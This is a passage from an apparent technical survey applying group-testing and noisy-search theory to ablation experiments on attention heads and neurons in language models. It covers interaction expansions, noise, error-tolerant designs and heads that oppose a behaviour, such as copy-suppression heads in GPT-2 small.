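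To recognize a bin with only one coefficient, the researcher repeats the tests with an additional group left running. If the bin contains one coefficient, its total drops to zero when that coefficient's set shares a head with the additional group, and otherwise stays the same. If the bin contains several, the total usually changes by some other fraction. For a bin with one coefficient, the results for different additional groups work as a classical group test that identifies the set. The researcher then subtracts the set's coefficient from the bins that contain it in the other two repetitions, which may leave another bin with only one.

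This takes on the order of sn tests in general, or sd log n if no interaction involves more than d components. For large n, d may grow no faster than about n^0.41. The saving appears only when n is large. In an example with six words and four non-zero coefficients, the general version takes 56 tests, while trying every combination takes 64.

The guarantee assumes that the sets with non-zero coefficients are a random sample of all sets of up to d components. This keeps too many of them from falling into the same bin, but it describes networks poorly. Of all sets of one, two or three heads among 144, 98 percent are triples and 0.03 percent are single heads. A random sample would contain almost no single-head effects, although single effects explained most of the variance in Yavuz's groups of neurons. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions overlap, because words with a strong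 pair interaction are likely to appear together in important triples too. The adaptive methods need no assumption about which sets have the non-zero coefficients.

### Are the coefficients sparse?

All these methods save tests only if most coefficients are zero. Kang and colleagues computed every coefficient for three trained models with about 20 inputs each: a breast cancer classifier and two language models that judged sentiment or answered questions. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly, and most of these belonged to small sets of inputs. However, the inputs were words, sentences or medical measurements rather than network components. For 144 heads with 2,000 nonzero coefficients and interactions of up to three heads, the formula for the fully adaptive method still gives about 34,000 tests.

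For the John and Mary circuit, the gradual response of the backups suggests that pairs account for most of the interaction. The average loss from ablating a backup rose by 0.013, 0.024 and 0.019 as the three primaries were removed one after another, and pair interactions alone would produce roughly equal steps. The primaries and backups have 11 single effects and form 24 pairs of one primary and one backup, which makes 35 coefficients. But the other 133 heads also have small effects, so there may be few coefficients that are exactly zero.

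Whether redundant heads give a sparse expansion depends on whether the researcher expands over the heads removed or the heads kept. Suppose any one of m interchangeable heads keeps the behavior intact. The loss, expanded over removed heads, then has a single non-zero coefficient, for the set of all m. If the researcher expands the score over kept heads instead, all 2^m − 1 non-empty subsets have non-zero coefficients. The difference arises because swapping the masked and unmasked states turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction, which *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves for words in a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) splits a model's output into an AND part and an OR part and applies the Möbius transform to each in whichever direction, masked or unmasked, suits it.

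Less complete redundancy can need many coefficients in either direction. Suppose that self-repair fully compensates for the loss of any two of six heads, but the behavior disappears completely once any three are gone. The expansion by ablated heads then has 42 non-zero coefficients, one for every set of three or more heads. In units of the total loss, they are 1 for each set of three, −3 for each set of four, 6 for each set of five and −10 for all six. Two numbers, k = 6 and t = 3, describe the same rule in threshold testing.

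### When a loss reaches its limit

There are also many more non-zero coefficients if the score can't fall any further after one joint cause is complete. If completing one, two or all three of the earlier pairs {5, 40}, {62, 63} and {90, 131} lowers the score by exactly 3, there are seven non-zero coefficients: 3 for each pair, −3 for each combination of two pairs, and 3 for all three pairs together. In general, b disjoint joint causes produce 2^b − 1 non-zero coefficients. Ten pairs produce 1,023, and the one for all ten together involves 20 heads.

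In this case, the search gives the wrong answer as well as taking longer. Ablating all 144 heads lowers the score by 3. Leaving heads 1 to 72 running and ablating the rest also lowers it by 3, because both heads in {90, 131} are still ablated. The coefficients of all sets that include any of heads 1 to 72 therefore sum to zero, and the search drops those sets. It then finds {90, 131} with a coefficient of 3, which accounts for the full drop from ablating all 144 heads, and stops without finding the other two pairs. To find them, the researcher has to leave a member of the known pair running and search again, as in yes-or-no testing.

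Erginbas and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no group of non-zero coefficients adds up to zero, or at least no group that can share a bin. This holds if all coefficients are positive, and it holds with probability one if they are independent draws from a continuous distribution. Saturation violates the assumption systematically, because each negative coefficient offsets positive ones. Whether an efficient search is possible without the assumption is an open question.

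As a partial remedy, Wendler and colleagues modify the search to replace each reading with a randomly weighted sum of readings, which usually keeps coefficients from cancelling. Each sum for a pool S takes up to 1 + n − |S| ordinary tests. In an experiment with simulated bidders valuing combinations of 98 goods, the plain search used about 3,000 queries for one type of bidder and had an average relative error of 57 percent. The modified search eliminated the error but used about 229,000 queries.

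A researcher can reduce the risk by choosing a measure that doesn't reach a limit early. A logit difference can keep falling after the model has started to prefer the wrong answer, whereas accuracy on a single prompt can't fall below zero. The researcher can also ablate some random pools afterwards and compare the losses with those the coefficients predict. In the example with three pairs, ablating a pool that contains {5, 40} but not {90, 131} would reveal the mistake.

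### Errors that grow through subtraction

Bins with a total of zero are easy to recognize only if readings are exact. In practice, the average loss depends on the sample of prompts and replacement values, so an empty bin has a small non-zero total. Wendler and colleagues treat anything below 0.001 as zero in their experiments. For ablations, a tolerance that is too low leads to unnecessary tests on empty bins, while one that is too high discards bins with weak effects and bins with strong effects that nearly cancel.

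Subtraction makes the errors larger. Aghilar and colleagues show that if each reading can be off by ε, a difference between two readings can be off by 2ε, and a difference between two such differences by 4ε. The direct formula for a coefficient of d heads combines 2^d readings, so its error can reach 2^d ε. With six heads and readings accurate to 0.05, the error can reach 3.2, more than the entire score in most of the examples above. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, but the coefficient's typical error is still eight times that of a reading. In the adaptive search, an error in a recorded coefficient carries over to every later reading from which the researcher subtracts that coefficient.

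It helps to use the same prompts and replacement values for all the pools in a comparison. For pair interactions, Aghilar and colleagues evaluate the four necessary combinations on the same sample of replacement values, so errors common to all four cancel. They prove that this is more precise than using four separate samples if errors are correlated strongly enough between combinations that differ by one component.

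Random pools with ordinary regression don't avoid the difficulty, because nested sets are hard to tell apart. A set of four heads and the same set plus a fifth give different predictions only for pools that contain the first four and leave out the fifth. Erginbas and colleagues show that standard recovery guarantees require each head to be included in a pool with probability at most about 0.16. At that probability, only about one pool in 1,800 distinguishes the two sets, and the number of pools needed grows exponentially with d.

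### Versions that tolerate noise

Erginbas and colleagues assume exact readings and leave noise to future work, suggesting that noise-tolerant group testing designs could replace the fixed groups in their partially adaptive method. The 2024 design has a noise-tolerant version that still needs on the order of sd log n tests. Its proof assumes that interactions are in random places, that all non-zero coefficients have the same magnitude, and that each bin total has an independent error of fixed size. The last assumption leaves out much of the problem, because a bin total is computed through many subtractions. With eight groups, it can combine 256 readings, and its error is then typically 16 times that of a single reading.

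Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius expansion amplifies noise. SPEX instead uses the Fourier expansion, in which each set contributes a fixed amount whose sign depends on whether an even or odd number of its members is masked. The terms are orthogonal, so small errors in the readings cause only small errors in the coefficients. SPEX spreads the coefficients over bins, as the 2024 design does, but identifies each set with an error-correcting code, which still gives the right answer if a few readings are misleading. The researcher can then calculate the Möbius coefficients from the Fourier coefficients.

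SPEX found interactions in model inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. On the larger inputs, it predicted the output under random masking up to 20 percent better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. With the settings from those experiments, however, testing 144 heads would take about 31,000 ablations per prompt. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to reduce that number. The Fourier expansion also describes joint causes less compactly than the Möbius expansion. A loss that occurs only when all d members of a set are ablated has one Möbius coefficient but 2^d Fourier coefficients, or four for a pair of heads and 1,024 for a set of ten.

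## Noisy ablation outcomes and how designs tolerate them

The yes-or-no designs described so far mostly assume that every outcome is correct. But a pool can score below the cut-off on the prompts a researcher uses even though its average over all prompts that show the behavior is above it, or the reverse. Some of these errors are random and become rarer with more data, but others are systematic and remain when the test is repeated.

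### Sources of error

For a fixed prompt and fixed replacement values, an ablation has one exact effect, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Repeating the test on the same prompt gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences, so repetition helps only with new prompts.

The effect of an ablation varies a lot between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues ablated each connection in GPT-2 small separately, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. Suppose ablating a pool lowers the score by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a test is positive when the average drop exceeds 0.9. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, and the test wrongly comes out negative 16 percent of the time. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 and the error rate is 2 percent.

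A search can test every pool on the same prompts or draw fresh prompts for each test. With the same prompts, a given pool always gives the same result, so the noise-free designs apply. But the joint cause they find may hold only for those prompts, so it needs to be checked on new ones. Fresh prompts make the errors roughly independent between tests, which most of the theory of random noise assumes.

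A selection rule can turn small differences in score into large differences in the result. Méloux and colleagues reran a gradient-based circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The average Jaccard index of two circuits (the connections in both divided by the connections in either) was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their connections. Part of this instability arises because the search estimates ablation effects from gradients, which is noisier than real ablation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, made the circuits more stable in many of their tests by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves. Pooled ablation doesn't need gradients, but its cut-off can still magnify small differences in score.

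Rounding adds a smaller error, up to 0.5 logits in Yavuz's low-precision runs. It matters only for tests that score near the cut-off, which a researcher can rerun at higher precision.

Relative scores can be unstable. On one subject–verb prompt, Wu and colleagues saw a circuit's relative error jump from 0.27 to about 80 when they *added* connections to it. They attribute such extreme values mostly to division by a very small number, because the full model barely distinguished the two verb forms on those prompts. In a pooled test, averaging the losses first and dividing once is safer than averaging a separate ratio for each prompt.

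The type of ablation shifts results systematically. On one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of averages, and took the median of the scores instead of their sum. The new circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 with the old one. Zero ablation and resampling also gave conflicting results for the same neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment. Using more prompts makes each method's result more precise but doesn't bring the two results closer together. To find out whether a joint cause depends on the method, a researcher has to repeat the search with another type of ablation.

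### Prompts that use different mechanisms

Averaging over prompts can also make components look like a joint cause when they aren't one on any single prompt. Suppose a model scores 3 on every prompt, relying on head A alone for half of the prompts and on head B alone for the other half. Ablating either head lowers the average to 1.5, and ablating both lowers it to 0. With a cut-off of 1, only ablating both gives a positive test, so a search reports {A, B} as a joint cause. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes this false result look more certain.

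Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that ordinary circuit searches mix mechanisms in this way. They combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit from the mixed dataset recovered 92 percent of the model's behavior on addition and 70 percent on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −17 percent on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone scored 12 percent on addition, so the mixed circuit was not the single shared mechanism it appeared to be. Only 28 percent of its connections appeared in both separate circuits.

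A circuit found on one version of a task can fail on another version of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested 136 pairs of variants to see whether each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, allowing for sampling noise. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list recovered 93 percent of the behavior on those questions but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth object.

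Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues found more overlap, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased datasets. However, they did not paraphrase the subject–verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

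For pooled ablation, the simplest precaution is to store each prompt's score as well as the average. In the example with heads A and B, ablating A leaves some prompts with a score of 3 and others with a score of 0, but none near the average of 1.5. The researcher can then split the prompts by score and search each group separately. Rai and colleagues form such groups automatically by clustering prompts according to the estimated importance of each connection. Because these estimates come from gradients, they may miss differences that involve only dormant backups.

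### Models of noise

The theory describes errors with a few simple models. The table pairs each one with the kind of ablation error it fits best.

| Model | Rule | Ablation error it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips | Each outcome flips with probability ε | Fresh prompts for each test, with scores about equally far from the cut-off on both sides |
| False negatives only (Z-channel) | A positive pool tests negative with a fixed probability | Self-repair that hides the loss on some samples of prompts |
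| False positives only (addition noise) | A negative pool tests positive with a fixed probability | General damage from ablating many heads |
| Dilution | Each responsible item in a pool fails to count with probability ϑ | Heads that matter on only some prompts |
| Erasure | A test gives no result with a fixed probability | Scores too close to the cut-off to call |
| Adversarial errors | Up to e outcomes are wrong, in the worst possible places | Shifts that particular combinations of heads cause every time |

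Aldridge and colleagues define all the random models in the table, and note that most work on threshold testing assumes adversarial errors instead.

*Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime* (2021) traces the dilution model to Hwang. In classical testing, dilution is unlikely to hide several responsible items in the same pool, because the test comes back negative only if none of them counts. With ϑ = 0.2, a pool with two responsible items tests negative 4 percent of the time. According to *Boolean Compressed Sensing and Noisy Group Testing* (2009), on the order of k log n/(1 − ϑ)² tests are enough. For ϑ = 0.2, that is about 1.6 times as many as without dilution. The best pool size also changes with the level of dilution, but *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) shows that it stays close to the noise-free value when dilution is light.

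Joint causes are much more vulnerable to noise than single causes, because every member has to register for the test to be positive. If a pool contains one complete set of three heads, and each head registers on 80 percent of prompts independently of the others, a single-prompt test is positive only about 51 percent of the time.

An undecided outcome (an erasure) does less harm than a wrong one (a flip), so leaving doubtful outcomes undecided can help. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. It repeats a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of a dataset, keeps the components that appear often enough, and leaves borderline ones undecided. The resulting circuits changed little between random seeds. A researcher who has stored a pool's score on each prompt can do something similar without running the model again. They can recompute the pool's outcome on random subsets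 of the prompts and mark it inconclusive if the results fall on different sides of the cut-off.

### The price in tests

A noise-free test with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information. If each outcome flips with probability ε, a test yields at most 1 − H(ε) bits, where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

is the binary entropy. The counting bound therefore becomes approximately

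m ≥ log₂ C(n,k) / (1 − H(ε)).

Aldridge and colleagues explain that this limit also holds for adaptive designs. The argument is the same as for sending a message over a noisy channel, with the identity of the responsible set as the message.

For a triple among 144 heads, the bound rises from 19 tests to 21 at a flip rate of 1 percent, 27 at 5 percent, 36 at 10 percent and 68 at 20 percent. If 10 percent of tests are inconclusive instead of flipped, the bound is 21 tests. If 10 percent of outcomes on one side of the cut-off are wrong and those on the other side are always right, it is 25. The bound is the same whichever side the errors are on, because *Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) gives both one-sided models the same capacity (the most information a test can yield on average).

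The bound also suggests how to divide a fixed number of forward passes between prompts and pools. Suppose every pool is as far from the cut-off as in the earlier example, where the loss averages 1 and varies by 0.5 between prompts, and the cut-off is 0.9. With 100 prompts per pool, the bound is about 2,240 passes. With one prompt per pool, 42 percent of outcomes are wrong, but the bound is only about 1,040 passes. In principle, then, spreading the prompts over many pools is better than measuring a few pools precisely. But this requires a decoder that makes full use of very unreliable outcomes, which simple search methods can't do.

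### Repeating tests

The prefix search for three heads takes up to 28 tests. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the chance that all 28 outcomes are right is 5 percent. The simplest remedy is to run each test several times on fresh prompts and take a majority vote. With seven repeats, the whole search is right 93 percent of the time, and with nine, 98 percent. For a longer search of 47 tests, the figures are 88 percent with seven repeats and 96 percent with nine.

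Running each of the 28 tests nine times takes 252 runs, more than the 144 needed to ablate every head once. There are two easy ways to reduce this number.

A researcher can average the scores instead of counting votes. Counting votes discards information about how far each score is from the cut-off. If scores are normally distributed around their mean, averaging six repeats is as reliable as a majority vote over nine.

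It also helps to stop repeating a test as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose the researcher repeats each test until one outcome leads the other by three. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the leading outcome is wrong once in 730 tests, and each test takes 3.7 repeats on average. The 28-test search then takes about 105 repeats in total and is right 96 percent of the time. For real ablations the reduction in repeats may be larger, because many pools score far from the cut-off and need few repeats.

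All these methods assume that errors are independent across repeats, so they can't remove the shift that a pool's irrelevant heads cause in every repeat. Reordering the heads and searching again is a better check because it puts different irrelevant heads in the pools.

### Binary search with changing probabilities

The methods above make sure of each outcome before moving on. Another approach accepts that some outcomes are wrong and keeps a probability for every possible answer. To find the end of the shortest positive prefix, the researcher proceeds as follows:

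1. Give each of the n positions in the ordering the same probability.
2. Ablate the prefix that contains as close as possible to half of the total probability.
3. If the test is positive, multiply the probabilities inside the prefix by 1 − ε and those outside it by ε. If it is negative, do the opposite. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one position is likely enough.

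With a flip rate of 10 percent, a negative result from ablating heads 1–72 raises the probability that the position is in 73–144 from 50 to 90 percent. The probability that it is in 1–72 is still 10 percent, so later tests can return the search to that half if the result was wrong.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, proved that a method of this type needs an average of

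(log₂ n + O(log log n) + O(log 1/δ)) / (1 − H(ε))

tests to find the right position with probability at least 1 − δ. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a matching lower bound for the leading term. If some positions are more likely from the start, the entropy of the starting probabilities replaces log₂ n in the leading term. For 144 heads, log₂ n is 7.2 bits. If ten heads with a suitable known function together have a 90 percent chance of containing the answer, the entropy is only 4.2 bits.

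For finding three heads in GPT-2 small, the method saves no tests over stopping at a lead of three. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) quotes an explicit formula from Burnashev and Zigangirov, which gives a total of about 95 tests, compared with 90 for the lead rule at the same reliability. (Neither figure includes the checks between searches.) For three neurons among 36,864, the formula gives about 140 tests, compared with 240 for the lead rule, which needs a lead of four in such a long search. In experiments, Gretta and Price's own method beat plain repetition when there were about a thousand positions or more.

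A more realistic model of noise makes outcomes less reliable near the boundary. The problem is then like finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population. Doses near the right one kill close to half, so telling them apart takes many trials. For a prefix search, let pⱼ be the chance that ablating the first j heads gives a positive result on a random batch of prompts. If ablating more heads never turns a positive result negative on any batch, pⱼ never falls as j grows. The search finds two neighboring positions where pⱼ is close to a target such as one half, or between which it crosses that target.

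A nearby answer is good enough for a dose, but a neighboring position in an ordering of heads may belong to an irrelevant head. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the method returns the right head if ablating that head raises the chance of a positive result from below 40 to above 60 percent. If several heads raise it gradually, the method may return any of them. This precision also requires many tests. A test that is wrong 40 percent of the time yields about one-eighteenth as much information as one that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and at the 40 percent error rate, finding one position among 144 takes roughly 250 tests. A prefix search therefore works better with larger batches of prompts near the boundary, which make pⱼ rise more steeply.

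### Designs that tolerate a set number of errors

A fixed design can have enough redundancy to survive errors in any of its tests. For the strike-out method to tolerate up to e wrong outcomes, the researcher makes two changes:

- The design has at least 2e + 1 pools that clear each false candidate, instead of one.
- The researcher strikes out a candidate only if it lies inside at least e + 1 negative pools.

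A true set lies inside a negative pool only when that pool's outcome is wrong. This happens at most e times, which is too few to rule the set out. A false candidate has at least 2e + 1 clearing pools. At most e of these can wrongly test positive, so at least e + 1 test negative, which is enough to rule the candidate out.

For the three disjoint pairs among 144 heads, 170 random pools were enough without errors. Tolerating any five wrong outcomes, again with a 99 percent chance of success, takes about 520 pools. A guarantee for every possible arrangement costs more. Bui and colleagues, in their 2019 work on complex designs, quote an upper bound on the order of

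(2e + 1) · ((r + s)/r)^r · ((r + s)/s)^s · (r + s) ln(n/(r + s))

tests. For three pairs this is about 490 tests without errors and 5,300 with five, before constant factors. Their own design multiplies the number of tests by a further factor in exchange for fast decoding, whose running time grows only with a power of log n.

The same approach works for threshold testing, which Bui and colleagues treat as the case of a single group. For any t components and any k − t others, at least 2e + 1 pools must contain all of the t and none of the others. With k = 6 and t = 3, the same formula gives about 1,200 tests without errors and 13,000 with five errors, again leaving out constants and the factor for fast decoding. By comparison, the noise-free adaptive search for the same six heads took at most 56 tests.

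Five errors in 520 tests is a rate of only about 1 percent, while a flip rate of 10 percent would make about 52 outcomes wrong. Bui and colleagues cite a design by Abasi that tolerates a fixed fraction of errors, on the order of 1/72 for three pairs. But its bound on the number of tests, r¹¹(4s)^(r+7) ln n, exceeds ten trillion in this case.

If outcomes flip at random, a design doesn't need to protect against the worst possible pattern of errors, so a rule based on the proportion of each pair's pools that are negative needs far fewer pools. When each head joins a pool with probability 1/2 and outcomes flip 10 percent of the time, pools that contain a true pair are negative 10 percent of the time. Pools that contain a given false pair are negative at least 25 percent of the time, and for most false pairs the rate is 44 percent. By a normal approximation, about 1,000 pools are enough to separate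 the three true pairs from all the others with 99 percent probability. This is six times the noise-free number, but a tenth of the 10,296 tests needed to try each pair once.

### Exact results for random noise

For classical group testing, Chen and Scarlett (2024), in *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, found the exact number of tests required, as n grows, when random noise flips positive and negative outcomes with equal probability. Their result covers two standard random designs, one with independently drawn pools and one in which all items join nearly the same number of pools.

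As in the noise-free case, the number of tests is the larger of two terms, one for the information in each test and one for masking. Without noise, one pool that contains a responsible item and no other responsible items can be enough to identify it, but with noise the item must appear in enough such pools that flipped outcomes are unlikely to make it look irrelevant. The decoder in the proof compares every possible set, which is practical only for small problems.

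Coja-Oghlan, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy group testing via spatial coupling*, gave two efficient algorithms that also allow different rates of false positives and false negatives. One identifies all but a vanishing fraction of the responsible items with the number of tests in the capacity bound, which no design can beat, even an adaptive one. The other finds the exact set with the fewest tests possible for designs that put every item in the same number of pools. It is still unknown whether another fixed design could need fewer. They also found that a flip rate of just 1 percent markedly increases the number of tests needed, and that with noise, making half of the pools positive is not always best.

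Two other results cover special cases. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (2024) gives exact thresholds, for both adaptive and fixed designs, when a constant fraction of all items is responsible. In *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections*, Li, Chai and Zhang (2026) assume that infected people cluster in a known contact network. This leaves fewer possible answers, which lowers the minimum number of tests, and they prove conditions for exact recovery with and without symmetric flips. Responsible heads might likewise cluster in the graph of connections between heads, but none of the studies described here has tested this.

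### Guarantees for joint causes

If a behavior has a single minimal breaking set, the classical results for noisy tests hold with false positives and false negatives swapped, because finding that set is equivalent to classical group testing on the heads left running. The algorithms from Coja-Oghlan and colleagues therefore apply, as long as no other breaking set exists outside the known one and the model tolerates pools that ablate most of its heads.

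For threshold structures, Aldridge and colleagues describe a decoder that judges each item separately, by how well its presence in pools predicts their outcomes. Its guarantee covers general random noise when k stays fixed and n grows. The number of tests is about log₂ n divided by the information that one responsible item's presence gives about an outcome. For six responsible heads, a threshold of three and pools of 64 heads, this is about 85 tests without noise and 134 at a flip rate of 10 percent, though both figures are too optimistic when there are only 144 heads. Simply counting positive pools took about 450 pools without noise, and the same approximation gives about 730 with it. Flips multiply every difference between positive rates by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 here, and the number of pools needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that factor.

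The exact thresholds do not apply when there are several separate joint causes, because their proofs assume that one responsible item is enough for a positive test. A weaker guarantee covers any noise-free design with m tests, which still works under independent flips if the researcher repeats each test on the order of log m times with fresh prompts and takes the majority result. For the 170-pool design and a flip rate of 10 percent, running each pool eleven times gives a 95 percent chance that every majority result is right. That takes 1,870 tests, nearly twice as many as the proportion-based rule needs for the same three pairs.

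## Opposing components, general damage and limits on pool size

Testing on more prompts makes a noisy outcome more reliable, but it doesn't help when the network violates a design's assumptions. Some components work against a behavior, so ablating them can bring it back. And if a pool is large enough, ablating it breaks the model no matter which components it contains.

### Heads that work against a behavior

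*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), that lower the logit of the correct name in the John and Mary sentence. Like the three primary heads, they attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. When the sign of their output was reversed, an attended name ranked among the five highest-scoring tokens 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

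McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained in *Copy Suppression* what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect and improves the model's predictions overall. The head lowers the right name's logit only because that name also appears earlier in the sentence.

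Other models have such heads too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists two in Pythia-160M, 9.1 and 9.5, for the same task. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searched for small sets of heads whose ablation improves a model. Ablating one set raised SmolLM3's accuracy on new arithmetic questions from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. The gains on two other tests, BoolQ and HellaSwag, were only 2.35 and 1.29 percentage points.

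Monotonicity is violated only when ablating a head brings back a behavior that another ablation has removed, so a higher score alone isn't a violation. Whether a head can do this depends on what else is in the pool. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three primary heads, head 10.7's direct effect on the score changed from negative to positive. McDougall and colleagues attribute part of this change to there being less copying to suppress without the primary heads. In their measurements, weaker suppression by the two negative heads accounts for 39 percent of the self-repair. Much of the opposition therefore disappears before the researcher ablates the opposing heads, so adding them to the pool probably restores less than their effect in the intact model suggests.

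The effect also varies with the stage of training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the outputs of copying heads with fixed averages at the point in training where four models did worst on the name task. This raised the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80, but the same heads were not harmful at every stage of training.

### How one opposing head misleads a search

Suppose that heads N, A and B contribute −1, 2 and 1 to a score of 2, and that a test is positive when the score falls below 0.5.

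| Heads ablated | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| N | 3 | Negative |
| A | 0 | Positive |
| B | 1 | Negative |
| N and A | 1 | Negative |
| N and B | 2 | Negative |
| A and B | −1 | Positive |
| All three | 0 | Positive |

The only minimal breaking set is {A}. A prefix search ablates components in the order N, A, B. The tests of {N} and {N, A} are negative and the test of {N, A, B} is positive, so the search keeps B. It then tests {B} and {B, N}, which are both negative, so it keeps A as well. The test of {A, B} is positive, and the search returns that set, which looks like a joint cause even though ablating A alone is enough to break the behavior.

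Leaving out each member in turn exposes this mistake, because the test is still positive when A is ablated without B. This check is sufficient if effects add up. A member passes only if ablating it lowers the score, and when that is true of every member, ablating fewer of them can't do more damage. The check can fail when effects don't add up, as in the toy network from Hadad and colleagues, where two components cancel each other.

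Fixed designs are more vulnerable to opposing heads. In the 170-pool design for three pairs, about 42 pools contain any given true pair, and about 21 of these also contain any given opposing head. If that head restores the behavior in even one of those shared pools, the strike-out method discards the pair.

### Group testing with inhibitors

Molecular biologists have a similar problem when they screen DNA samples, because some samples, called inhibitors, cancel the signal of others. De Bonis and Vaccaro (1998), in *Improved Algorithms for Group-Testing with Inhibitors*, studied a model from Farach and colleagues in which a pool is positive if it contains at least one responsible item and no inhibitor. In an ablation experiment, the opposing heads are the inhibitors.

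De Bonis and Vaccaro connected this problem to cover-free families. With h inhibitors, a one-round design needs a pool that contains a given responsible item and no inhibitors, since otherwise the item never produces a positive result. The researcher doesn't know in advance which items are inhibitors, so the design must include such a pool for every possible set of them. An adaptive search can avoid many of these pools. Hwang and Liu (2003) note that a randomized search by Farach and colleagues takes on the order of (k + h) log n tests.

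Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, use random pools and count the positive pools each item appears in. An inhibitor appears in none, an irrelevant item in some, and a responsible item in many. Hwang and Chang (2007), in *The identification of positive clones in a general inhibitor model*, allow any rule for how many inhibitors it takes to cancel a given number of responsible items. Their decoder tries every possible set of inhibitors and ignores the negative pools that contain a member of that set. A responsible item appears in none of the remaining negative pools when the set is correct, while any other item appears in at least one whichever set is tried. Chang, Fu and Shih, in *Threshold Group Testing on Inhibitor Model*, combine inhibitors with a threshold.

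In the table, j is the number of inhibitors needed to cancel a positive result.

| A pool is positive if it contains | Rounds | Order of tests | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible item and no inhibitor | Fully adaptive | (k + h²) log n | De Bonis and Vaccaro, as Hwang and Liu report |
| The same | One, with a small chance of error | k log n if h is at most of order k; (h²/k) log n if h is much larger | Ganesan and colleagues |
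| A responsible item and fewer than j inhibitors | Four stages, one of them sequential | ((h/j)² + h + k) log n | De Bonis and Vaccaro, as Hwang and Chang report |
| A responsible item, with any rule for cancellation | One | (k + h)² log n | Hwang and Chang |
| At least t responsible items and fewer than j inhibitors | One | (k + h)^(t+1) log(n/(k + h)) | Chang, Fu and Shih |

For three responsible heads and two inhibitors among 144 heads, the first row gives about 50 tests and the fourth gives about 180, ignoring constant factors. With six responsible heads, a threshold of three and two inhibitors, the last row gives about 17,000 tests.

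*Pooling designs for clone library screening in the inhibitor complex model* (Chang, Chang and Hwang, 2010) gives a one-round design for joint causes that works for any cancellation rule. It uses a cover-free family that separates any r components from any s + h others, instead of only s. For three pairs and two inhibitors among 144 heads, a calculation with random pools shows that such a design exists with about 1,900 pools. The same calculation without inhibitors gave about 640.

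These inhibitor models fit neural networks only loosely. In the simplest one, a single inhibitor cancels any number of responsible items, so ablating all 144 heads would leave the behavior intact. Hwang and Chang's general rule avoids this absurd result, but it still assumes that ablating any responsible head alone breaks the behavior. *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (2015) describes inhibitors that cancel only particular responsible items, which is closer to a head that suppresses what certain other heads copy.

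All of these models also assume that each item has a fixed role, but head 10.7 doesn't. In *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors*, Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2018) add hybrid items that can be responsible or inhibitory depending on conditions, which they leave to future work to define. Designs that use the measured size of the effect may be a better choice here, because they allow negative coefficients and don't need a separate rule for cancellation.

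### A cheap check for monotonicity

The first check needs no new tests. The researcher searches the stored outcomes for a positive pool contained in a negative one. Each such case is a violation unless noise caused it.

The second check starts from a known breaking set. For a set of three heads, the researcher divides the other 141 into 12 random pools of at most 12 and ablates each pool together with the set. If the test is monotone, all 12 outcomes are positive. A negative outcome means the added pool contains an opposing head, and splitting the pool can locate it. An opposing head and a supporting head in the same pool can offset each other, so repeating the check with another random division is worthwhile.

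Ablating components one at a time is less reliable for this purpose. McDougall and colleagues found that when they ablated head 10.7, head 11.10 often took over its suppression, so the measured effect of the ablation was too small.

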